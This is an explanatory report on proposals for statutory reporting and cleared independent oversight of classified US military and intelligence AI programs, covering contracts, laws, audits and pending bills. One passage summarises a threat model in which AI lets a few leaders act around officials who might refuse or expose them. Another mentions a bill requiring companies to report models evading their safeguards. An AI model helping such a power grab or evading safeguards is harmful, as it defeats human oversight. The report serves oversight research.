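# Proposals for statutory reporting and cleared independent oversight of classified AI programs

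## What is a classified AI program, and who outside the agency can see it?

A classified AI program is the development, purchase or use of artificial intelligence by or for a government agency when the program's existence, its details or the data it handles are classified (officially secret). In the United States, the armed forces and intelligence agencies run most such programs. The public and the press cannot examine them, and courts seldom do, so oversight falls to the few people who have legal access. Members of Congress and legal scholars have proposed giving those people more information. Some proposals would require regular reports to congressional committees or a senior official's signature before certain uses. Others would send in auditors and inspectors with security clearances, or require agencies to publish summaries that omit classified information.

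### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that eight companies would put their most advanced AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The software goes onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to Secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

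The Pentagon described the purpose in general terms, as combining data, improving situational awareness and helping service members make decisions. It described the permitted uses only as "lawful operational use". The figures it published are for GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday unclassified work, which more than 1.3 million personnel had used in five months. They do not cover what the models do on the secret networks.

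Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use, despite earlier requests. Her questions are a fair list of what an outsider cannot find out. She asked for the full contract language and whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms. She also asked whether AI plays any part in selecting targets, how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of AI output, and whether it runs AI over bulk data about Americans. Hegseth was not legally required to answer, because a letter from one senator has no legal force, even when that senator sits on the relevant committee.

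### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had already lost one supplier over the contract terms. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had served defense and intelligence agencies since 2024 and built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security users. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to yield. When it did not, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government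 to sabotage or spying.

The Pentagon argued that defense software must be available for every lawful purpose, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not foresee the surveillance AI makes possible.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear that case, and Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case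 Next?*, 2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, the technology chief of Palantir, a large defense software contractor, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

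Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to their contract, and this fact from the California record is probably more useful for the question of oversight than either ruling. The company had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic had this little visibility even though the Pentagon had vetted it for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work.

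### Classification, clearance and need to know

A security clearance alone gives a person access to very little classified information, which helps explain Anthropic's position. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is an official finding that a person may receive information up to one of these levels. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that someone who controls the information has decided that the person requires it for an official task. Agencies add further restrictions for the most closely held military work, called special access programs, and often keep a list of the people admitted.

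Members of Congress are an exception because their office makes them eligible for access without a clearance. Their staff do need clearances, and the need-to-know rule still limits what an agency will show either group. As a result, a legislator may have to judge a technical system without a knowledgeable aide in the room.

Whether the ordinary rules on government AI apply at all depends on a separate legal category, the national security system. This is, roughly, a government information system used for intelligence, for command of military forces, as part of a weapon, or for other work critical to military or intelligence missions. Any system that handles classified information also counts. Routine payroll and personnel software does not, unless it is itself classified. The category covers the whole system, so harmless facts about it can be exempt from the ordinary rules along with the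 secret ones.

### How the civilian rules leave these systems out

Civilian agencies must publish AI use-case inventories, which list the AI systems they use and what they use them for. Congress put this duty into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, but with exemptions that Patel (2023) describes in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators for the Brennan Center for Justice. The Act left out the intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Department of Defense from keeping inventories. Other agencies had to publish theirs only "to the extent practicable", with allowance for sensitive law enforcement and national security information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI kept those exclusions and added one for all national security systems.

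The draft rules the White House budget office (OMB) wrote under that order had the same gaps. They set minimum practices to make sure AI was accurate and respected people's rights, but exempted national security systems. Agencies did not have to list even the programs they had already described in testimony to Congress. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but the memorandum OMB issued that April to replace the earlier rules also exempted national security systems.

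In October 2024, President Biden tried to create a parallel, secret list. His memorandum told agencies to compile annual inventories of their high-impact national security AI, meaning uses that called for extra safeguards because of their consequences for rights or safety. Patel (2025) pointed out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that the memorandum contained no provision for making the inventories public. Such inventories help an agency's own managers, but they help outsiders only if another rule entitles them to read the lists.

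### Who may look inside

Outside the agency, members of Congress have the best claim to see a classified AI program. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, mostly in closed session. The defense committees (the armed services committees and the appropriators who handle defense) oversee the military. Together, these committees write the yearly laws that authorize and fund the programs, which gives them more leverage than the right to ask questions would.

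Fewer members of Congress are told about the most sensitive matters. The president may limit notice of certain covert actions to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. The Secretary of Defense may omit a special access program from the regular report to the defense committees and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each. A classified AI program could be handled in either way, leaving nearly every member of the committees responsible for it unaware of it.

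Two kinds of auditor can also see these programs. An inspector general works inside an agency but has legal protection for independent audits and investigations, and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and employs cleared staff, though it cannot sue or issue a subpoena for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Its reviews of the FBI's use of facial recognition, a less secret field, show some of what an outside auditor can find. In 2016 GAO found that the FBI had never measured how often its system produced false matches. In 2021 it found that the FBI did not track which outside facial recognition systems its employees were using, so even an honest official could have given a congressional committee a wrong answer about them.

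### The duty to keep the committees informed

The broadest legal reporting duty, 50 U.S.C. 3091, predates modern AI and does not mention it. The statute requires the president to ensure that the congressional intelligence committees stay "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and that any illegal intelligence activity is reported to them promptly. It also states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from these committees merely because the information is classified.

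The duty covers only intelligence activities, so it does not obviously apply to an AI tool that the Army uses to plan supply convoys or pick targets. Information about such tools reaches Congress, if at all, through the defense committees and whatever duties Congress has written for them. The intelligence committees have a right to be informed, but the statute expressly does not require their approval before an activity begins. A companion section qualifies the agencies' own duty by calling for "due regard" for the protection of sensitive sources and methods. Neither section defines "fully", so the officials who run a surveillance program are the first to decide whether they must tell the committees about a change of AI model inside it.

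More specific laws try to remove that discretion. A provision that obliges an agency to tell Congress something is a reporting mandate, and the form it takes makes a large difference to what Congress receives:

- A report is a written account, usually due on a fixed date. Staff can keep it, check it and compare it with last year's.
- A notification is a short notice that an event has happened or is about to, due within a set time. The report that a president owes Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities is in substance a notification.
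- A briefing is an oral presentation. Members can ask questions, but may come away with no document and no permission to discuss what they heard.
- A certification is a signed statement by an official that some condition holds. It may contain very little information. Its value is that a named person answers for it if it proves false.

A single law can require both incident reports and regular certifications. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 2026 bill that would require the Pentagon's AI contractors to report serious security incidents to the department within 72 hours. They would also have to certify, at least every 90 days, that the information they had already supplied was still accurate and complete.

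### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, doubts that a report to Congress would be enough. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that previews her 2025 book of the same name, she argues that national security decisions already take place in one black box, because they are classified, the congressional committees have small staffs and limited expertise, and judges largely defer to the executive. Many AI systems are a second black box, since neither their users nor, in general, their programmers can trace why a system produced a given recommendation. When an agency uses such a system to make national security decisions, overseers have a harder time seeing those decisions, and the officials who made them may not fully understand them.

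Deeks worries that secrecy makes even well-meaning people sloppy and prone to groupthink, and that AI makes the results harder to catch. In a review of her book, Patel writes that legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or that an intelligence report in front of them came partly from an AI tool. Without that information, they cannot tell which incidents deserve an investigation.

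Patel also sees a problem with one of Deeks's proposals, which would require notice to Congress about AI similar to the notice it gets of covert actions and military deployments. Those rules apply to discrete, reportable events. An AI system that supports a battlefield headquarters may run around the clock, and Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs count as events. Congress also may not want to examine these systems, since both parties agree that AI is the key to competition with China.

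Secrecy seems to be a larger obstacle to oversight than the opacity of the models, and one that a statute can do more about. Even if nobody can fully explain a model's inner workings, an agency can still record what its staff asked the model, test how often it errs and log what people did with the answers. Claude Gov stored its risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them because it lacked access. Congress can grant a legal right of access.

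Opacity can still help the government in court. At the May hearing in the Anthropic case, Judge Neomi Rao called the company's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the unpredictability of such tools helped justify the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply risk. A month earlier, the same court had refused to suspend the label. It was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

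The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI can do work that once took many officers and officials, a few leaders could act without the people who might have refused an order or exposed it. Classification could hide what the leaders were doing from colleagues who would object, and insiders at the company that supplies the model could take part.

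## What must agencies already tell Congress about classified AI, and have they done so?

Since 2022, Congress has used its yearly defense and intelligence laws to give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies a few AI duties. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees about autonomous weapons and its plans for more advanced AI. The intelligence agencies must write AI policies and evaluate their models, but the same laws require them to send Congress almost nothing about the results. None of the provisions described below requires a list of classified AI programs. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the Pentagon has met its deadlines, because it has no general duty to publish what it sends the committees.

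The two laws are the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy, and the Intelligence Authorization Act (IAA), which Congress often enacts inside the NDAA. Each is named for a fiscal year, so the FY2026 laws date from December 2025. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 NDAA, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The table lists the main duties that bear on oversight. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

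| Provision | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 IAA, section 6702 | Standing duty to set AI policies | December 22, 2024, then yearly review | Intelligence agencies only | Internal policies |
| FY2024 NDAA, section 251 | A change to Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the change | Defense committees | Briefing |
| FY2025 NDAA | Each year | Yearly through December 31, 2029 | Defense committees | Report on lethal autonomous weapons |
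| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | A waiver of Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the waiver | Defense committees | Unclassified written notice, with a classified annex if necessary |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1533 | A milestone in the model assessment work | 30 days after the milestone | Defense committees | Briefing |
| FY2026 NDAA, section 1535 | Fixed date | January 31, 2027 | Defense committees | Report on advanced AI |
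| FY2026 IAA, section 6602 | Standing duty to evaluate AI and find reusable systems | December 18, 2026 for the reusable systems | Intelligence agencies only | Internal records |

### The intelligence agencies

Section 6702 of the FY2023 IAA comes closest to a general AI law for the intelligence agencies. It requires the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates those agencies, to set policies on how they acquire, build and use AI. Congress amended the section in 2023 to specify what the policies must cover. The list in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* includes how agencies should monitor a model's performance, when they should retrain or retire it, when they should test it for vulnerability to attack, and how they should document any synthetic data used to train it. It also includes how models should be audited and which documents an auditor should receive.

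However, the section does not name an auditor or give anyone the right to conduct an audit. It also does not require an inventory of AI systems or a report to Congress. A neighboring section of the same law likewise keeps most of the paperwork inside the executive branch. Before an intelligence agency signs or renews a software contract, its head must certify to the Director that the product is up to date (or explain why not), that it can work with new technologies such as AI, and that no alternative is superior. The Director may exempt an agency if complying would pose security or operational risks. The intelligence committees and the defense appropriators receive only the Director's guidance on the subject.

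In section 6603 of the FY2026 law, Congress extended these policies to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments, and the Director must apply them "to the greatest extent possible." The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the Director picks, must also set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. These rules would cover a model from one of the companies in the May 2026 agreements if an intelligence agency ran it on a classified network. The current U.S. Code text still does not require anyone to show Congress the standards or any test results.

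Section 6602 requires each agency to track and evaluate how its AI performs, including whether the AI is safe, lawful and trustworthy. It also gives the intelligence community's chief information officer a year to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*, 2025). This is the closest these intelligence provisions come to an inventory, but it is a poor substitute because a sensitive system that one agency built for a single program is least likely to qualify as common and reusable.

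These internal records could still help Congress. The intelligence committees have a general right to be kept informed, so they can ask for an agency's evaluations, and section 6602 makes it hard for the agency to claim it never did any. But someone on the committee has to know enough to ask. Congress also seems to have been wary of requiring more intelligence reports. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which contains both sections, also has a section titled "Modification and repeal of reporting requirements."

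### Autonomous weapons and their waivers

Congress has gone furthest on weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that a person might exercise this judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously, without anyone steering it.

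Weapons subject to the directive's review need approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before it goes into operation, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements if there is an urgent military need.

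For years the public could not tell whether anyone used this process. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, and that December DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department had not confirmed whether any weapon had completed or was undergoing review. The FY2024 NDAA dealt only with the rules themselves, requiring that the defense committees receive a briefing within 30 days whenever the secretary of defense changes the directive, covering the change and the reasons for it.

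A year later, Congress used the FY2025 NDAA to require an annual report on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Officials still said little in public about which systems they had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024).

Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA then required faster notice of waivers. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of granting one, and must give its rationale, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The legal publication Lawfare points out that the section also gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis. The main notice must be unclassified, so staff without the right clearance can read everything except the details in the classified annex.

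Basumallik and colleagues praise this sequence as an example of Congress building on its own earlier work, but they find a gap in the waiver rule. The Pentagon must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but it does not have to tell the committees if it extends the waiver. A waiver can also have no end date. Later annual reports might omit a waiver granted in an earlier year, so an emergency exception could become permanent without Congress noticing. They suggest that the Pentagon notify the committees of every extension and regularly update them on open-ended waivers.

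Two other limits seem more serious for classified AI in general. The duties concern weapons, and much military AI is not a weapon. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, finds and identifies objects in imagery and video for military commands. Such software may influence a decision to strike, but a human or a separate system fires. A change to the software or an error in it would probably trigger none of the three duties.

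The duties also depend on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. If a new version of the directive exempted some class of weapon from senior review, that class would no longer need waivers, and the section 1061 notices for it would stop without any change in the law. The committees would get their 30-day briefing on the new version and could respond with legislation, but the change would already be in force. Pending FY2027 bills would write some of the policy into statute.

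### Model assessments and the AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1533 comes closer to covering ordinary military AI. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who is responsible for AI across the department. By June 2027, the team must produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and checks against the department's ethical principles. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems under the framework by January 1, 2028. It must also brief the defense committees within 30 days of each significant milestone, beginning with the team's creation, which was due by June 1, 2026.

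The definition of a "major" system leaves a large gap. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year inside the department, and it excludes those that are used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and have not entered operational use. GenAI.mil, with more than a million users, clearly qualifies, but a model used by a few dozen analysts in a special access program would not, even if it informed very serious decisions.

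Some floor is defensible, because the Pentagon has hundreds of AI uses and a team that had to assess every small experiment might assess none of them well. But the number of users is a poor measure of risk, and an even worse one for secret programs, because the need-to-know rule keeps their number of users down. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the exclusions may cover the Pentagon's most advanced AI work, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. It is also unclear how far the framework will apply to systems below the floor. Congress could have added a second test based on use, so that a system involved in targeting or surveillance counted as major whatever its size.

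The timetable is also slow. The first required assessments are due two years after the law, while AI companies release new frontier models many times a year. Congress set no minimum level of performance, so the Pentagon will both choose the standard and apply it. Lawmakers had some reason to leave out a minimum, because a technical threshold in a statute goes out of date quickly and is hard to amend. The milestone briefings are probably the best part of the section, because they give the committees several chances to object before the work is finished.

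Section 1535 creates the AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work). Its tasks include forecasting the technology's development, studying how adversaries may use it, and writing a policy on evaluation, governance and human decision-making. Harper (2025) reported for DefenseScoop that the deputy secretary must send the committee's findings and an estimate of the resources AI will need to Congress's defense committees by January 31, 2027.

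This report will be about plans, so lawmakers could learn a good deal from it about how the Pentagon thinks about advanced AI but very little about which models it runs on secret networks today. The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once a quarter, so it may have met just three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates with less authority, who may put off the hard disagreements and write something that merely satisfies the statute. After submitting the report, the committee continues until the end of 2027 with nothing further to deliver.

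The Pentagon had several smaller reporting duties in 2026. It had to update the defense committees by June 16 on security standards for its AI contractors, and brief them by August 1 on "sandboxes", the isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI. A report on threats to the department's AI and its defenses against them was due on August 31, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512 ("Artificial intelligence and machine learning security")* (2025).

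Congress can enforce a demand for information by limiting funds. Another section of the same act limits funding for a project to link the military's command networks until the secretary of defense provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes that limit but mentions no similar condition on the model assessments or the steering committee. If the Pentagon is late with either, the defense committees will have to press for it through letters, hearings and the next year's bill.

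### How NSPM-11 replaced the Biden memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum replacing the executive branch's own rules on national security AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance." The rescission ended the yearly inventory of high-impact uses and the extra safeguards for those uses.

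Trump's memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and for leaving the government dependent on single vendors. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes it as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden's guardrails on military AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, but it does not say how anyone outside the chain of command would find out if they failed.

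Congress lost less than it may appear when the Biden inventory ended, because agencies were never required to publish the lists. Still, a committee can demand an existing inventory. Without one, an agency may truthfully reply that it has no complete list, and the committee must either accept that or order the agency to compile one.

An inventory could return as part of a new governance policy. NSPM-11 gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements." The policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate," and those rules include use-case inventories. The two bodies have wide discretion over whether to include one.

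The published text of NSPM-11 requires reporting only within the executive branch, not to congressional committees. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology. Section 1061 also sets a 30-day deadline for notice of weapon waivers, but that notice goes to Congress. Under NSPM-11, White House officials will review the government's strategy for managing AI risks and its methods for testing AI.

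This is not surprising, because a presidential memorandum is an instruction to subordinates. The memorandum does not release the Pentagon from any duty in the NDAA, and it requires agencies to act consistently with existing law. In one case it should lead to a report to Congress, because Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and any change to the directive triggers the 30-day briefing under the FY2024 act.

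The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. It may be late, or it may have issued one without releasing it. If it did finish on time, the defense committees were entitled to their briefing by October 3, so their members should know which of these is true. The status of the governance policy is unconfirmed. The memorandum's classified annex was due by the same date, and it could be complete and in use without leaving any public trace. It might contain reporting rules that the published text lacks. Nobody outside the government can sue over the deadlines, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

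### What GAO found about inventories and staffing

GAO, Congress's audit office, has produced the best public evidence on whether agencies follow AI rules. Its work on civilian AI inventories is a useful comparison for classified programs because civilian agencies have fewer secrets. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had declared about 1,200 current or planned AI uses. It also found that agencies had not met all of their legal requirements on AI, and made 35 recommendations. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), so keeping the inventories accurate has probably become harder.

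The Pentagon's exemption limits what auditors can review. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it could review the inventories of all but the Department of Defense. Yet department officials told GAO that components had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026). That total doesn't show which uses are classified or which ones matter, but it weakens the argument that a departmental list would be impractical to compile.

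The October report mainly covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in the technology through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* for Military Times, reported that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured. In August 2025 the Pentagon had made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

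GAO also found problems in the division's wider program. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a detailed account of the findings on an AI news blog, reports that the Responsible AI working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete.

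GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The Marine Corps replied that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models provided too little information about their data and algorithms. Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. However, GAO asked each component about only one AI use and cautioned that the answers do not represent the whole department.

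These findings matter for section 1533 because Congress gave the model assessments to a team under the CDAO, and the part of that office with the most relevant job was 70% vacant. The team can borrow people from elsewhere in the department, and the assessments are not due until 2028. But unless staffing improves, the assessments may be rather superficial, even if the committees receive their briefings on time.

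The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage. Its record of carrying out earlier recommendations is mixed. After a 2022 report, the department set up a process for reviewing its AI strategy each year, and GAO considered that recommendation met. The Pentagon partly agreed with another recommendation, to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. It drew up a plan in August 2024 and said it needed more money, but more than a year later GAO had received no further information. In the October report, the auditors suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations, which were still open in May 2026.

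GAO's review took about two years, from September 2024 to October 2026, and began because senators requested it in a report on the FY2025 defense bill. An audit like this can show that a council stopped meeting or that an office is empty, but it is far too slow to warn Congress about a particular deployment.

### Late, not yet due, or simply private

The shortfalls in GAO's review are failures to carry out internal plans. An empty office, for example, does not prove that the Pentagon failed to send Congress a report. The public record contains almost nothing about the reporting duties, for several different reasons.

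Some deadlines have not arrived. The steering committee's report is due at the end of January 2027, and the intelligence agencies have until December 18, 2026 to identify reusable systems. Other duties may never have applied. The requirement to brief Congress on changes to Directive 3000.09 became law after the directive's 2023 update, so the Pentagon has not had to give a briefing unless it has changed the directive since. Likewise, section 1061 requires no notices if the deputy secretary has granted no waivers since December 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has granted no waivers or has granted some without reporting them.

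A few items should have reached the committees by now. At least one annual report on lethal autonomous weapons should have come due since the FY2025 act. If the Pentagon created the model assessment team on schedule, the first briefing about it was due by July 1, 2026. The smaller updates on security and sandboxes were due in the summer. There is no clear public sign that any of these were delivered, but that is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadlines. Committee staff can receive a document or briefing without announcing it, and they may not be allowed to announce it if the material is classified.

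The steering committee is the only case that outsiders have tried to follow closely. The Pentagon had to create it by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had created the committee or that the committee had met. They did not treat this as proof of delay, because the statute does not require the Pentagon to announce either event. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee, but there is no public record of whether he got one.

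Congress could clear up much of this confusion by publishing a log of the dates on which the Pentagon delivers its reports. Those dates are seldom secret, even when the contents are, and the log would let outsiders see whether the Pentagon missed a deadline or delivered a report privately.

A log would not show whether the reports were any good. The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon grew from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael of the Pentagon said that officials now use AI to help write them and that this has sharply cut the time it takes. Faster drafting may well free staff for better work, but it may also give committees fluent reports that nobody at the Pentagon or in Congress has examined closely.

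The largest gap would remain even if the Pentagon submitted every report on time. None of the provisions in the table requires it to send Congress the terms it agreed with an AI company, or to report which models it uses on classified networks to help select targets. It could have met every deadline and still have told Elizabeth Warren nothing about the May 2026 contracts.

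## What would the bills of 2026 require agencies and companies to report?

Several bills from 2026 would give Congress some of the information that the enacted laws leave out. The Senate's intelligence bill would require intelligence agencies to describe new uses of AI before adopting them. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed requiring a list of every AI system that can read raw surveillance data. Other senators have proposed requiring AI companies to tell the Pentagon when someone steals a model or a model evades its safeguards. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

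### New uses of AI in the intelligence agencies

The broadest proposal for the intelligence agencies is section 705 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), numbered S. 4615. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a report on every "novel use" of AI that any agency is considering for the next 12 months. A use is novel if it meets any one of three tests:

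- The AI capability has not previously appeared in an intelligence agency's inventory of AI use cases.
- The use breaks a restriction recorded in such an inventory.
- The use is high-impact, as executive-branch policy defines that term.

The first report would be due 90 days after enactment, and another every 180 days after that until the section expires on October 1, 2032. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, the committees would receive about a dozen reports.

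Each report must describe the proposed application, its hardware and software, its expected risks and advantages, and any measures to reduce the risks. It must also cover the testing done so far, the testing still needed, whether the agencies can pay for that testing, and any expected increase in costs. The information on unfinished testing may be the most useful to the committees, because they could authorize more money for tests. The section does not require a legal analysis or an estimate of how many Americans' data a system would handle.

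The main benefit of section 705 is early notice, because a committee that hears about a tool while an agency is still considering it can object before anyone depends on it. However, the text of the bill does not guarantee this early notice, although the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the reports as coming before deployment. If one report arrived in April and the next in late September, an agency could think of a new use in May and start it in August, and neither report would include it. Agencies would also probably not have to describe systems they were already running when the law took effect.

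A more basic problem is that the definition relies on inventories and policies that may not exist. The bill cites section 6702 for the inventories, but that section does not require any. The Biden memorandum did require them and was still in force when the committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 20, 2026, but President Trump rescinded it 16 days later.

On a literal reading, an agency with no inventory must report every AI capability it considers, because all of them are novel. Its lawyers could argue that the novelty test makes no sense without a list to compare against. It is also unclear what counts as high-impact. Agencies could borrow the civilian definition, and the pending governance policy may supply another. It would be safer for Congress to define high-impact use in the bill and require the inventory there too.

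Under one of the three tests, an agency that plans to use AI in a way its own inventory forbids would have to tell the committees in advance and describe the risks it expects. This test seems likely to produce unusually frank reports. The reports must be classified, with no unclassified version even for Congress, so only cleared staff could work on them.

### AI in targeting

Section 702 of the same bill would give the Director 60 days to review the agencies' policies on using AI to produce or check intelligence that informs lethal strikes, and 90 days to review every workflow that uses AI this way. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, would study how frontier models could introduce bias or mistakes, where the mistakes arise and how to catch them. A report would be due to the intelligence committees within 180 days of enactment.

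This report would have to identify the AI tools, the tasks they perform, and how much autonomy each one has. It would also have to state whether a person must review a tool's output before anyone distributes it, and whether the agencies tell users about a tool's limits, such as the date when its training data ends or the databases it cannot reach. An analyst who does not know that a model's training data ended a year ago could easily mistake an outdated answer about who lives in a building for a current one.

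Section 702 would require a report that answers Elizabeth Warren's question about AI in target selection, but only for the intelligence agencies. The report would reveal less about what military commands do with the intelligence, although it must describe how the agencies divide the work with the armed forces. Its main text must be unclassified, which would make it easier for the committees to release, but neither they nor the Director would have to publish it. Congress would also get only one report, which could be out of date within months.

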